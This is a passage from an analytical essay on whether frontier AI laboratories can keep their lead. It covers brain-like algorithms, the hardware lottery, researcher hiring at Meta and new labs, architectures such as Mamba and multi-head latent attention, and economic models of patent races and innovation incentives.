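xAI and Meta both worked within the current paradigm, in which large training runs are useful even when they don't guarantee success. Byrnes expects a different one. He argued in 2025 that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that the method that does will resemble the human brain's. His guess is that someone could train a human-level system of this kind from scratch on about one consumer gaming GPU. If so, tens of thousands of people and organisations could build one.

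Byrnes regards the cortex, the outer part of the brain, as a single learning algorithm repeated across its surface. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and that researchers have not found it. He thinks language models make up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. He also points out that LSTMs and transformers follow different scaling curves, so the curves for today's models need not apply to a very different method.

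Critics have several replies:

- Someone would probably have found such a profitable method already. Byrnes answers that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. But nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on better suitcases.
- Weak versions would come first. Developers would notice them and perhaps combine them with language models, giving the richest laboratories time to get involved. Byrnes thinks there would be little warning, because a brain-like system would not get a head start by imitating human text. By the time it did anything impressive, it might need no more than 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence.
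- One GPU may not have enough memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. At one byte each they would fill 100 terabytes, while a top gaming card in 2025 had 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. This reply assumes that an artificial version would need a parameter for every connection.
- Several newer designs, such as Mamba, match the transformer without greatly exceeding it. One critic takes this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that all these designs may share a limitation that a different approach would not have.

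The one-GPU figure depends on Byrnes's own theory of what the brain calculates, and no working system supports it. But a much less extreme claim would still threaten the leaders if it were true. One of his critics puts the compute of a human brain over a lifetime of learning at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025. If a method came anywhere near the brain's efficiency, hundreds of companies could afford to train a model with it.

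Low training costs would let challengers compete, but a company with a million chips could still try thousands of variations at once, or run a huge number of copies of the best one. To stay ahead, a small laboratory would have to get from its first impressive result to a decisive one before the leader understood the method. Byrnes expects this step to take two years at most and possibly no time at all. Two years would give the leader plenty of time to copy the idea, since rivals matched o1 within months.

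### The hardware lottery

Chips might also lose value because they suit the new method badly. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the important ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were a poor match for them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team could train a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs, chips originally designed for video games.

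The transformer benefited from existing hardware because it relies on large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do best. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, need operations that run slowly on the same chips. A future paradigm might depend on many small sequential steps, or on fetching scattered pieces of data from memory.

A new method that ran poorly on existing chips would also hurt most challengers, since they use the same chips as the leader. If the method ran at 2% of the usual speed on GPUs, a leader with a million GPUs would have the equivalent of 20,000, and a rival with 50,000 would have the equivalent of 1,000. The leader would still have 20 times as much compute. To gain from the change, the rival would need to get more suitable hardware before the leader could buy or design its own. New chips usually take years to develop, so an entrant that had prepared early could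 have a significant head start.

The hardware lottery also protects incumbents. A method that runs slowly on GPUs looks worse in early tests than it is, so researchers are likely to abandon it. The more the industry spends on chips for transformers, the better an alternative has to be before anyone builds hardware for it.

### When compute would stop conferring an advantage

A cheap new method would not by itself make large holdings worthless. At least one of the following would also have to be true:

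- More compute stops improving results, in research as well as in training. This could happen if a method reached its limit on a thousand chips and further progress depended on insight that experiments could not supply.
- The inventor makes decisive progress before anyone copies the method. To overtake a leader with 100 times as much compute, it would need a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100 at the leader's scale. Reasoning training, at about 10, would have fallen far short. The extrapolated 352-fold gain from the transformer would have been enough, but only if Google's rivals had gone on training LSTMs until 2023.
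- A challenger has hardware that suits the new method, and the leader cannot get enough of it in time.
- The leader does not put its chips to work on the method, either because it doubts the idea or because it needs them to serve customers.

So far, leaders have lost ground mainly because they didn't use their compute on the new method, not because they had too little compute or the wrong kind of chip. This happened to Google before GPT-3 and to Meta before R1.

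## Whether talent or a different method lets new laboratories in

Meta had plenty of chips when it fell behind on reasoning models, so in the summer of 2025 it set out to hire the researchers it lacked. Its hiring campaign is the closest thing to a test of whether a company that is behind can take the lead by hiring. Around the same time, several well-known researchers were leaving large companies to look for a method to replace the current one.

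### What researchers earn and where they go

Frontier laboratories pay more than the laboratories behind them, even for junior researchers. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China. Epoch AI guesses that this partly explains why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

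In early 2025, before Meta's campaign began, the venture-capital firm SignalFire compared the share of recruits who were still in their jobs after two years. Anthropic had kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

Start-ups can lose even their founders. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and three of its co-founders have since changed employers twice. Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026) reports that Metz rejoined OpenAI in early 2026 and moved to Meta in August. Barret Zoph also left OpenAI that month to join Google. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta and then moved in September to Anthropic, where he works on making models train and run more efficiently, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає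 Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026).

Thinking Machines has had less trouble getting chips than keeping staff. NVIDIA has invested in it and agreed to supply at least a gigawatt of its newest systems, starting in early 2027. That is about the scale of the data centre where Meta trained its latest models.

### Meta's hiring campaign

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Meta then spent billions more on recruitment, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that four prominent OpenAI researchers signed on in a single day. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* lists at least 16 recruits, ten of them from OpenAI. Jack Rae, a technical lead for pretraining at Google and the first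 author of the Gopher paper, left for Meta.

Meta's most famous offer went to Tulloch. *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the offer could have been worth $1.5 billion with the largest bonuses and a strong share price. Tulloch turned it down and joined a few months later on undisclosed terms. Such figures overstate what Meta paid, because its stock grants usually depended on performance and could take more than four years to vest. People who left early might forfeit much of the money.

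Some staff left within weeks of the laboratory's launch. Bert Maher, who had spent twelve years at Meta and worked on the machine-learning software PyTorch, went to Anthropic, and some of the new recruits returned to their old employers (The National CIO Review, *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit*). Tulloch stayed less than a year. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant.

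Meta released its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. Wang called them "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world" in an interview for Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*. Meta's own tests showed them matching or beating the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis was less impressed, giving Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had already scored 53, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 four weeks later. (Muse Wonder Full might do better, since Meta describes it as the more capable version.)

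Sixteen months and billions of dollars had therefore not bought Meta the lead, though several things other than the quality of its recruits could explain this:

- Time was short. Even Anthropic needed about three years to match GPT-4.
- Good researchers may not immediately make a good team, as Henderson and Clark's work on chipmaking equipment suggests, and Meta assembled its group from many rivals at once.
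- Meta may have had problems that hiring could not solve. *The Warring States Period*, a mid-2026 essay for investors, describes morale at historic lows and employees "drafted" to produce training data.
- Meta may have wanted cheap models as well as strong ones. The same essay found its earlier Muse Spark 1.1 cheaper than comparable Chinese models.

Meta's progress also can't be attributed to its new staff alone. The company was carrying out a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026), and it trained Muse Wonder in a new gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the models as the next step on the company's "scaling ladder". Nobody knows how the models would have turned out if the old team had used the same chips.

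Google offers a rough comparison in the other direction. It lost Shazeer and Jumper, then its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, two months later in August 2026, but it still briefly took first place on the same index that October. Any damage from the departures may appear only in later models, but both cases suggest that a few famous researchers change a large laboratory's position slowly, if at all.

### Laboratories that expect a new method

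Investors had begun to treat talent as the main constraint by mid-2025. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* observed that training costs had seemed to leave only five serious competitors a year earlier. A new group, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, had since claimed to compete on talent rather than compute. Some of these entrants expect to win with a different method.

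| Laboratory | Founded | Technical bet | Money raised | Earlier evidence for the approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | Models that generalise as well as people do | $7 billion by August 2026 | None published |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Models that predict how the physical world changes | About $1 billion | V-JEPA 2, built at Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | Learning from experience instead of human data | About $1.1 billion | AlphaZero, built at DeepMind |
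| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Automated cycles of experiments | Undisclosed | Its founders' work at Google on automated network design |

SSI has disclosed the least. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), Sutskever calls 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research now matters most again. He wants to solve the problem that models generalise much worse than people. In an interview in November 2025, he compared them to a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming contests and wins them, but is no better at other work than a talented student who practises for 100. A model that learned as efficiently as the second student could pick up a new job while doing it, but SSI has not explained how it would build one.

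In July 2026 Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment in the laboratory. SSI expected this to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes SSI's explanation that "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." NVIDIA (2026) attributes the increase to the investment and to access to its Vera Rubin systems. So whatever SSI has found apparently needs a lot of compute, unlike the one-GPU method Steven Byrnes expects.

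At that point SSI had no product or revenue. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its total fundraising at $7 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In late August, Martin Casado of the investment firm a16z wrote that he had access to a model, which he did not name, whose release would be the most important of the year. 机器之心 took this to be SSI's first model, but a16z has invested in SSI, so his praise is weak evidence. By mid-November, no SSI model had taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

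AMI Labs has a more public plan, because its founder, Yann LeCun, had spent years arguing for it as Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun thinks that predicting text will not teach a machine how the physical world works, and that predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what will happen. In a version that includes actions, training reduces this error:

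error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the current video frame, a is an action and y is the next frame. The encoder, E, turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the predictor, P, estimates the next list from the current one and the action. An encoder that gave every frame the same numbers would have no error but would have learned nothing. One way to prevent this is to compute E(y) with a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

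Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that were not in its training data. This is useful for robotics but far from the general ability of a language model. Success in this area might also not show up in the capability indexes, which consist mostly of tests for language models.

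Ineffable Intelligence is pursuing reinforcement learning with much less human help. Its founder, David Silver, led the development of AlphaZero, which received only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and learned by playing against itself. A network suggested moves and estimated who would win, a search through possible continuations found better moves, and training adjusted the network to predict those moves and the games' actual results. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after about four hours of training. Silver argues that a system that learns from people's knowledge, as reasoning models do, inherits the limits of that knowledge.

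AlphaZero relied on exact rules and a clear winner, which let it play millions of games and score each one automatically. Most work has neither, so Ineffable would need realistic environments and rewards that the system cannot exploit. The approach also needs a lot of compute. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's chips to generate games during four hours of chess training. If the method worked for general problems, laboratories with large data centres would be well placed to adopt it.

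Discovery Loop is even newer. Dean founded it with three other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to build systems that propose experiments, run them and use the results to choose the next ones. It will start by improving its own machine-learning algorithms, according to 刘's *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (2026). Le concedes that current models are not very good at producing original ideas, so people will help choose the ideas at first. Dean also pointed out that a small, well-funded team can now rent computing power that only companies like Google used to have. Google itself is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply cloud services and early compute, according to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026).

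### Alternatives that developers absorbed

Older alternatives to the transformer have had time to produce results, and developers who liked them usually combined them with their existing designs.

State-space models try to avoid the transformer's growing cost on long texts. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023. Like a recurrent network, it keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read:

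hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The summary after token t is hₜ, the token itself is xₜ, and the output is yₜ. Aₜ controls how much of the old summary survives, and Bₜ controls how much of the new token enters it. If each were a single number, an A of 0.9 at every step would leave only 0.5% of a token's effect after 50 more tokens. Mamba calculates these values from the token it is reading, so it can set A near 1 and B near 0 to skip filler and preserve something important. Each update is also linear in the previous summary, so a chip can combine many updates in parallel during training, which was not possible with the older recurrent networks.

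Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text up to five times as fast as a similar-sized transformer. But Mamba stores earlier text in a fixed-size summary, which cannot hold every detail. When Nvidia researchers gave models a phone book and asked for one person's number, Mamba models did much worse than transformers, which can access every entry.

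Nvidia's solution was a hybrid with attention in only about 7% of its layers. In 2024 it trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same data and found that the hybrid beat a pure transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. AI21 Labs had already released a hybrid called Jamba, and IBM later built one for its Granite 4 models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a related kind of layer for three-quarters of its attention-type layers. But MiniMax, which used a hybrid design in early 2025, went back to full attention for its M2 model because the hybrid had struggled with complicated reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use hybrids or anything similar.

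An ordinary language model needs 1,000 passes through the network to write a 1,000-token answer. A text-diffusion model starts with 1,000 blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and tries again on the rest. If it finishes in 50 passes, it has filled in an average of 20 tokens per pass. During training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens in real text and the model learns to restore them. BERT was trained in a similar way, but with a fixed share hidden.

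The start-up Inception Labs reported speeds of more than 1,000 tokens a second with its Mercury coding models in 2025. Google demonstrated its own diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, three months after Mercury appeared. Gemini Diffusion was much faster than Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and about as good at programming, but it scored 40.4% on GPQA Diamond, while Flash-Lite scored 56.5%. Filling in many words at once makes it harder to keep them consistent, so some researchers use block diffusion, in which the model writes blocks in order and fills in the words of each block together. Ant Group has converted ordinary language models into diffusion models, so a developer that switched could keep the benefit of its pretraining.

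DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) is a case of a follower improving the transformer itself. While it writes, a transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier token so that it need not recalculate them. MLA stores a compressed version instead:

c = W_D h

k = W_K c

v = W_V c

The vector h represents a token, W_D compresses it into the much shorter c, and W_K and W_V recover the keys and values. In each layer of DeepSeek-V3, MLA stores 576 numbers per token, including 64 for the token's position, whereas ordinary attention would store 32,768. At two bytes per number, this reduces the memory needed for a 100,000-token document across all 61 layers from about 400 gigabytes to 7.

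DeepSeek published MLA in May 2024 and reported that it saved memory and performed slightly better than ordinary attention. Moonshot later used it in Kimi K2, and the French developer Mistral in Mistral Large 3. Epoch AI cites MLA and GRPO as evidence of DeepSeek's excellent research judgement. MLA helped DeepSeek serve a strong model on few chips, but publishing it made the same saving available to everyone, including companies with far more chips.

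### How much room this leaves for entrants

Mamba, diffusion and MLA were relatively easy to adopt because a developer could test each one on a small model and keep its data, its chips and most of its training methods. JEPA and learning without human data would replace more of the system and make a pretrained language model less valuable. But incumbents would still have relevant expertise, because Meta and Google DeepMind produced the best evidence for these approaches and still employ people who worked on them.

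Some incumbents also have a financial stake in the start-ups that could replace them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in SSI in 2025 as well as backing Discovery Loop, and Google supplies SSI with chips. "The Warring States Period" notes that investors in such start-ups often have the right to get their money back first if an incumbent buys the company. An incumbent would acquire a new method faster by buying a successful entrant than by rebuilding the method itself.

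The new laboratories' absence from the top of the rankings is only weak evidence against them, because they are still young. Anthropic matched GPT-4 three years after its founding, an age that SSI will reach in mid-2027 and AMI Labs and Ineffable in late 2028. Anthropic was also scaling a method that its founders already knew, while these laboratories must first find one that works.

Entrants can raise a billion dollars on a founder's reputation, and SSI and Thinking Machines have obtained a great deal of compute. But no entrant has yet shown that it can turn a new method into a frontier model before larger rivals copy it. SSI's refusal to publish may make copying harder, but employees can take what they know to a rival. Gross left for Meta in 2025, a year after co-founding SSI.

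## Whether incumbents or challengers have more reason to pursue a breakthrough

A laboratory that could find a new method may have little reason to look for one. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether the leading firm or its challengers gain more from a breakthrough. They have reached opposite conclusions, depending on what they assume about how discovery works and what the loser keeps. Their models measure gains in profit, so they bear on leadership in capability only indirectly, in that the side with more to gain should spend more on research and succeed more often.

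### The replacement effect

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow compared a monopolist that faces no threat from competitors with a firm that earns nothing from the existing technology. Suppose the monopolist makes $36 million a year, and a new production process would bring its owner $144 million a year. A newcomer that invented the process would gain the full $144 million, but the monopolist would gain only $108 million because the new profit would replace the $36 million it already made. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this research, calls this the replacement effect, the economist Jean Tirole's term.

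Arrow would have called the new process a drastic innovation, because its owner can set a price without being constrained by competition from the old technology. His conclusion also holds for smaller improvements in production, but it is less reliable for new products. A monopolist can keep selling the old product to customers who will pay less, so it may earn more from the new product than a newcomer could. AI developers similarly sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

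These figures and the ones that follow come from a simple market analysed in *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), with its size chosen to give round numbers. If n firms use the existing technology, each earns (12 / (n + 1))² million dollars a year, so a monopolist earns $36 million and two competing firms earn $16 million each.

### Why a monopolist might outbid a challenger

In Arrow's model, a monopolist that does not invent the new process keeps its old profit. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added a challenger that will enter the market if it wins a patent. They treated research as an auction that the firm willing to spend the most is certain to win. In this model, a patent on a technology no better than the existing one would only serve to let a second firm in.

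| | Yearly profit if it wins | Yearly profit if it loses | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $36 million | $16 million | $20 million |
| Challenger | $16 million | $0 | $16 million |

The incumbent outbids the challenger and remains a monopolist, even if it never uses the invention. In general, it wins whenever

V > V_I + V_C

where V is the monopoly profit and V_I and V_C are what the incumbent and the challenger would earn in competition. This normally holds, because competition lowers prices and the two firms earn less between them than a monopolist would.

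The result holds only if the challenger has one way to enter. Vickers shows that if either of two patents would let the challenger enter, the incumbent has to win both to keep it out. That would cost $32 million to protect $20 million, so the incumbent would let the challenger enter.

### What changes when discovery is random

In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum replaced the auction with a memoryless race, in which spending buys a constant chance of success per unit of time, called the arrival rate. If developer i has arrival rate hᵢ, the probability that it has not succeeded after t years is e^(−hᵢt). The probability that it succeeds before everyone else is

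P(i is first) = hᵢ / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

because at every moment developer i accounts for that fraction of the total chance of a discovery. Suppose three developers have arrival rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 a year. Their chances of being first are 50%, 33% and 17%, and the expected wait for a discovery is 1/0.6 years, or 20 months. If two years pass without one, the chances and the expected wait are the same as at the start. Past research counts for nothing, so nobody is ahead until somebody wins.

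Reinganum's incumbent goes on earning its old profit until someone succeeds. For a drastic breakthrough, Vickers writes the value of being in the race as:

Incumbent: (π + x_I V − c(x_I)) / (x_I + x_C + r)

Challenger: (x_C V − c(x_C)) / (x_I + x_C + r)

Here x_I and x_C are the two arrival rates, c is the yearly cost of research, r is the interest rate, and V is now the total value of owning the breakthrough. The formulas differ only in π, the incumbent's current profit. Because of π, the incumbent loses less by waiting, so it spends less on research.

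In this example, π is $36 million and V is $1,440 million, the value of $144 million a year forever at 10% interest. An arrival rate of x costs 7,200x² million dollars a year. When neither firm can do better by changing its spending, the incumbent spends about $37 million a year and the challenger $47 million. The incumbent has a 47% chance of being first, so the replacement effect is only a slight handicap here.

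In an auction for the same breakthrough, each firm would bid up to $1,440 million, and neither would have an advantage. If the incumbent held back, the challenger would win and the incumbent's old profit would disappear anyway. In the random race, holding back delays the breakthrough. The expected wait is 6.5 years with both firms at work, but it would be 12.4 years if the incumbent stopped and the challenger carried on as before. The incumbent would earn its $36 million a year until then.

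If the breakthrough is small enough that the old technology can still compete with the new one, the incumbent again has Gilbert and Newbery's motive to keep the challenger out. Gilbert reports that one can easily construct plausible examples in which the incumbent then invests more than twice as much as the entrant, even when discovery is random.

Reinganum attributed the reversal to uncertainty, but Vickers thought this was overstated because the order of moves also matters. Gilbert and Newbery's auction in effect lets the incumbent commit its spending first, while the firms in Reinganum's model choose at the same time. In reply to Reinganum, Gilbert and Newbery modeled a race in which firms chose simultaneously and research involved no uncertainty, and the challenger was more likely to win.

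### When a follower gives up

One firm can be ahead of another only in a model where progress accumulates. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies firms whose chance of success grows with experience. In its simplest case, research is profitable for one firm but not for two, and neither firm can speed up. Even a tiny head start then makes the follower quit immediately, although its chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's. Both firms can see that the leader will be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower would have to quit then, so it quits now to save money.

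A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it could leapfrog the leader. This can happen if the project requires a preliminary discovery, which a lucky follower could make first. A follower can also catch up unnoticed if firms learn about each other's work only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues model this with firms that can take one step per period, or two at more than double the cost. Near the finish, tied firms both take two steps. A follower one step behind sometimes takes two steps and sometimes quits, and a follower two steps behind always quits. A larger prize keeps a follower that is one step behind competing for longer, but makes no difference to one that is two steps behind.

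AI developers do hide unreleased systems from one another, but followers have not quit as these models predict. Google kept going when it was two years behind, probably because an AI developer can earn money without being first, whereas the losers in these models get nothing.

### Whether leaders or followers try harder

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Vickers worked through a small version in his 1985 thesis. Two firms compete for a prize worth 1, which goes to the first to complete every stage. Completing stages at rate x costs a firm x²/2 per unit of time. The last column of the table shows the leader's chance of winning if both firms always made the same effort.

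| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning | Chance with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 (tied) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% | 69% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% | 88% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 75% |
| 1, 1 (tied) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |

The leader's extra effort adds five to eight percentage points. Most of its advantage comes simply from having fewer stages left.

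Followers can also be the ones who try harder. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, makes a firm's arrival rate depend on both its current effort and its accumulated knowledge:

h = λu + γz^ψ

In Doraszelski's model, a firm's chance of success depends on its current effort and the knowledge it has accumulated. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can put in less effort and still have a good chance of success, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. If knowledge has diminishing returns, the follower works harder throughout. Doraszelski's example is Celera Genomics, which challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project as the underdog in 1998. The project brought its target date forward by two years, but by Doraszelski's account Celera still finished a draft first.

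AI partly fits this pattern, since Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI but was increasing its compute spending faster. But this is weak evidence for Doraszelski's explanation, because Anthropic may simply have had more customers to serve or found it easier to raise money.

### Catching up before overtaking

In Reinganum's model, a challenger can go straight from having nothing to owning the best technology. Philippe Aghion and several co-authors developed models of step-by-step innovation, in which a laggard must match the leader before overtaking it, so the laggard is working first toward a tie.

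Suppose a leader earns 10 and a laggard earns nothing. If competition is mild, tied firms earn 4 each. A tied firm then gains 6 by pulling ahead, and a laggard gains 4 by catching up. If competition is fierce and tied firms earn only 1 each, a tied firm gains 9 and a laggard gains 1. Fierce competition therefore encourages tied firms to innovate but discourages laggards.

Reasoning models fit this description fairly well, because DeepSeek needed a base model comparable to the leaders' before it could match o1. A method that did not depend on pretraining would let a laggard skip that step, giving it more reason to pursue the method. This may partly explain why some new laboratories want to build models that learn from experience or video instead of text.

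### A test on disk drives

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) measured these incentives in the hard-disk industry, which Clayton Christensen made famous. The study covers manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, when 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch ones. In a draft of the paper, Igami (2013) reports that across five generations of drives, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did so adopted it about two years after the entrants.

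Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between old and new drives and how profits depended on the number of competitors. He then built a model in which firms look ahead and decide each year whether to enter, leave or adopt the new drive. He used it to infer the cost of adoption from what firms did, separately for incumbents and entrants. He then simulated the industry with firms ignoring one incentive at a time.

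Cannibalisation, the loss of a firm's own sales to its new product, explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. Incumbents could adopt the new drives more cheaply than entrants and had strong reasons to adopt them first, but neither advantage offset the sales they expected to lose. Some apparent slowness or complacency may therefore be a reasonable decision about profit.

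The estimate depends on the model's assumption that firms correctly anticipate how the industry will develop. It also concerns adoption rather than invention, since everyone in the industry knew which size was coming next. The closest parallel in AI is a developer that is slow to adopt a method others have already proved, as Meta was with reasoning models, though nothing suggests that it was protecting sales.

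### How well the assumptions fit AI

Frontier AI has several leading developers, which weakens the replacement effect. If the incumbent in the Reinganum example faced four challengers instead of one, each would outspend it by about 11%, down from 27%. The incumbent has less to gain by holding back, because someone else will probably make the breakthrough soon. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* finds that when anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit its spending first, the effect disappears and the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider.

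Having several incumbents also weakens the motive to keep newcomers out. In Vickers's market, three firms earn $9 million each, and a fourth would reduce each firm's earnings to $5.76 million. Each incumbent would pay up to $3.24 million to prevent that, but the newcomer would pay up to $5.76 million to get in. The incumbents would lose $9.72 million in total, but each would prefer that the others pay to keep the newcomer out. For a major improvement, however, Vickers finds that an incumbent outbids a newcomer, because it then also wants to beat the other incumbents.

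OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to hold back a breakthrough to protect their current models, because rivals will soon surpass those models. Google's profit from search advertising is closer to the monopoly profit that, in Arrow's argument, gives an incumbent less reason to innovate.

The assumption that the winner gets a lasting exclusive right fits worst. Rivals matched o1 within months, so the reward for being first was temporary. According to Gilbert, inventions that firms use internally tend to be worth more to large businesses, because the benefit grows with output. A method that halved the cost of running models would save $5 billion a year for a developer that spends $10 billion a year running them, but $50 million for one that spends $100 million. This gives large incumbents more reason to look for efficiency gains, even ones that rivals will eventually copy.

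An incumbent might also buy the challenger that makes the breakthrough. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if firms can sell patents, the most efficient researcher always wins the race, since an incumbent can buy the patent afterwards. In AI, an incumbent that expects it can buy or hire a successful start-up has less need to pursue the same research itself. But competition authorities might block a purchase, and a start-up that believed it had a decisive lead might refuse to sell.

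An incumbent's data centres affect its incentive to pursue a new method through their future earnings. The money already spent on them is not in itself a reason to avoid the method, because the developer cannot recover it either way. If the method needs a lot of compute, as reasoning training eventually did, owning data centres makes it more valuable to the incumbent. If it needs very little, it could reduce what the data centres earn, and the incumbent faces another version of the replacement effect. Holding back would then benefit the incumbent only if it significantly delayed the breakthrough, which is unlikely when many other laboratories are searching.

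Some developers may believe that the next breakthrough will bring a decisive and permanent advantage, in which case their current profits would hardly affect their decisions. If the prize in the Reinganum example were ten times as large, the incumbent's chance of being first would rise from 47% to 49.95%. Developers who believe in such a prize will change how much they spend, even if they are wrong.

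Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model AI competition without a single prize. Each of two firms earns a continuing profit of

π = e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability, Aⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.04, one more point of capability raises a firm's profit by about 10.5%. A leader 10 points ahead earns about four times as much as its rival, so the same advance is worth four times as much to the leader. This is the opposite of Arrow's result, but it follows from a formula that Fudenberg and Koh chose partly for simplicity. They also assume that development itself costs nothing, which is far from true in AI.

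The model includes a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader may advance to a certain point and then pause while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. A leader that paused for this reason would give up its lead voluntarily, without any change of method.

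## Whether automated AI research lets the leader find the next shift first

An incumbent's incentives may matter less if AI does most of the searching for new methods. The developer with the best models also has the best automated researchers, and if it has the most chips, it can run the most copies of them. It should therefore search faster than its rivals and find the next method first, which would make its automated researchers even better. If so, paradigm shifts would stop threatening the leader once AI could do AI research.

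The argument depends on four claims:

1. The leader's AI researchers are much better than its rivals'.
2. Running more of them, with more experiments, greatly improves its chance of being first.
3. AI that is good at improving the current method is also good at finding a different one.
4. Being first gives the leader a useful head start.

### What ten times the compute buys

Suppose each developer finds paradigm shifts at random, at a rate proportional to the square root of its research compute. Its chance of finding the next one first is then its share of the combined rate. A leader with ten times as much compute as a rival has √10, or 3.16, times the rival's rate, so it is first 3.16 / 4.16 = 76% of the time. Against five such rivals, it is first only 3.16 / 8.16 = 39% of the time, though it is still about three times as likely to be first as any one of them.

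Nobody has measured how the rate of such discoveries depends on compute, so the square root is an assumption. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

| Effect of ten times the compute on the arrival rate | Chance of being first against one rival | Chance against five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 67% | 29% |
| Multiplies it by 3.16 (square root) | 76% | 39% |
| Multiplies it by 10 (proportional) | 91% | 67% |

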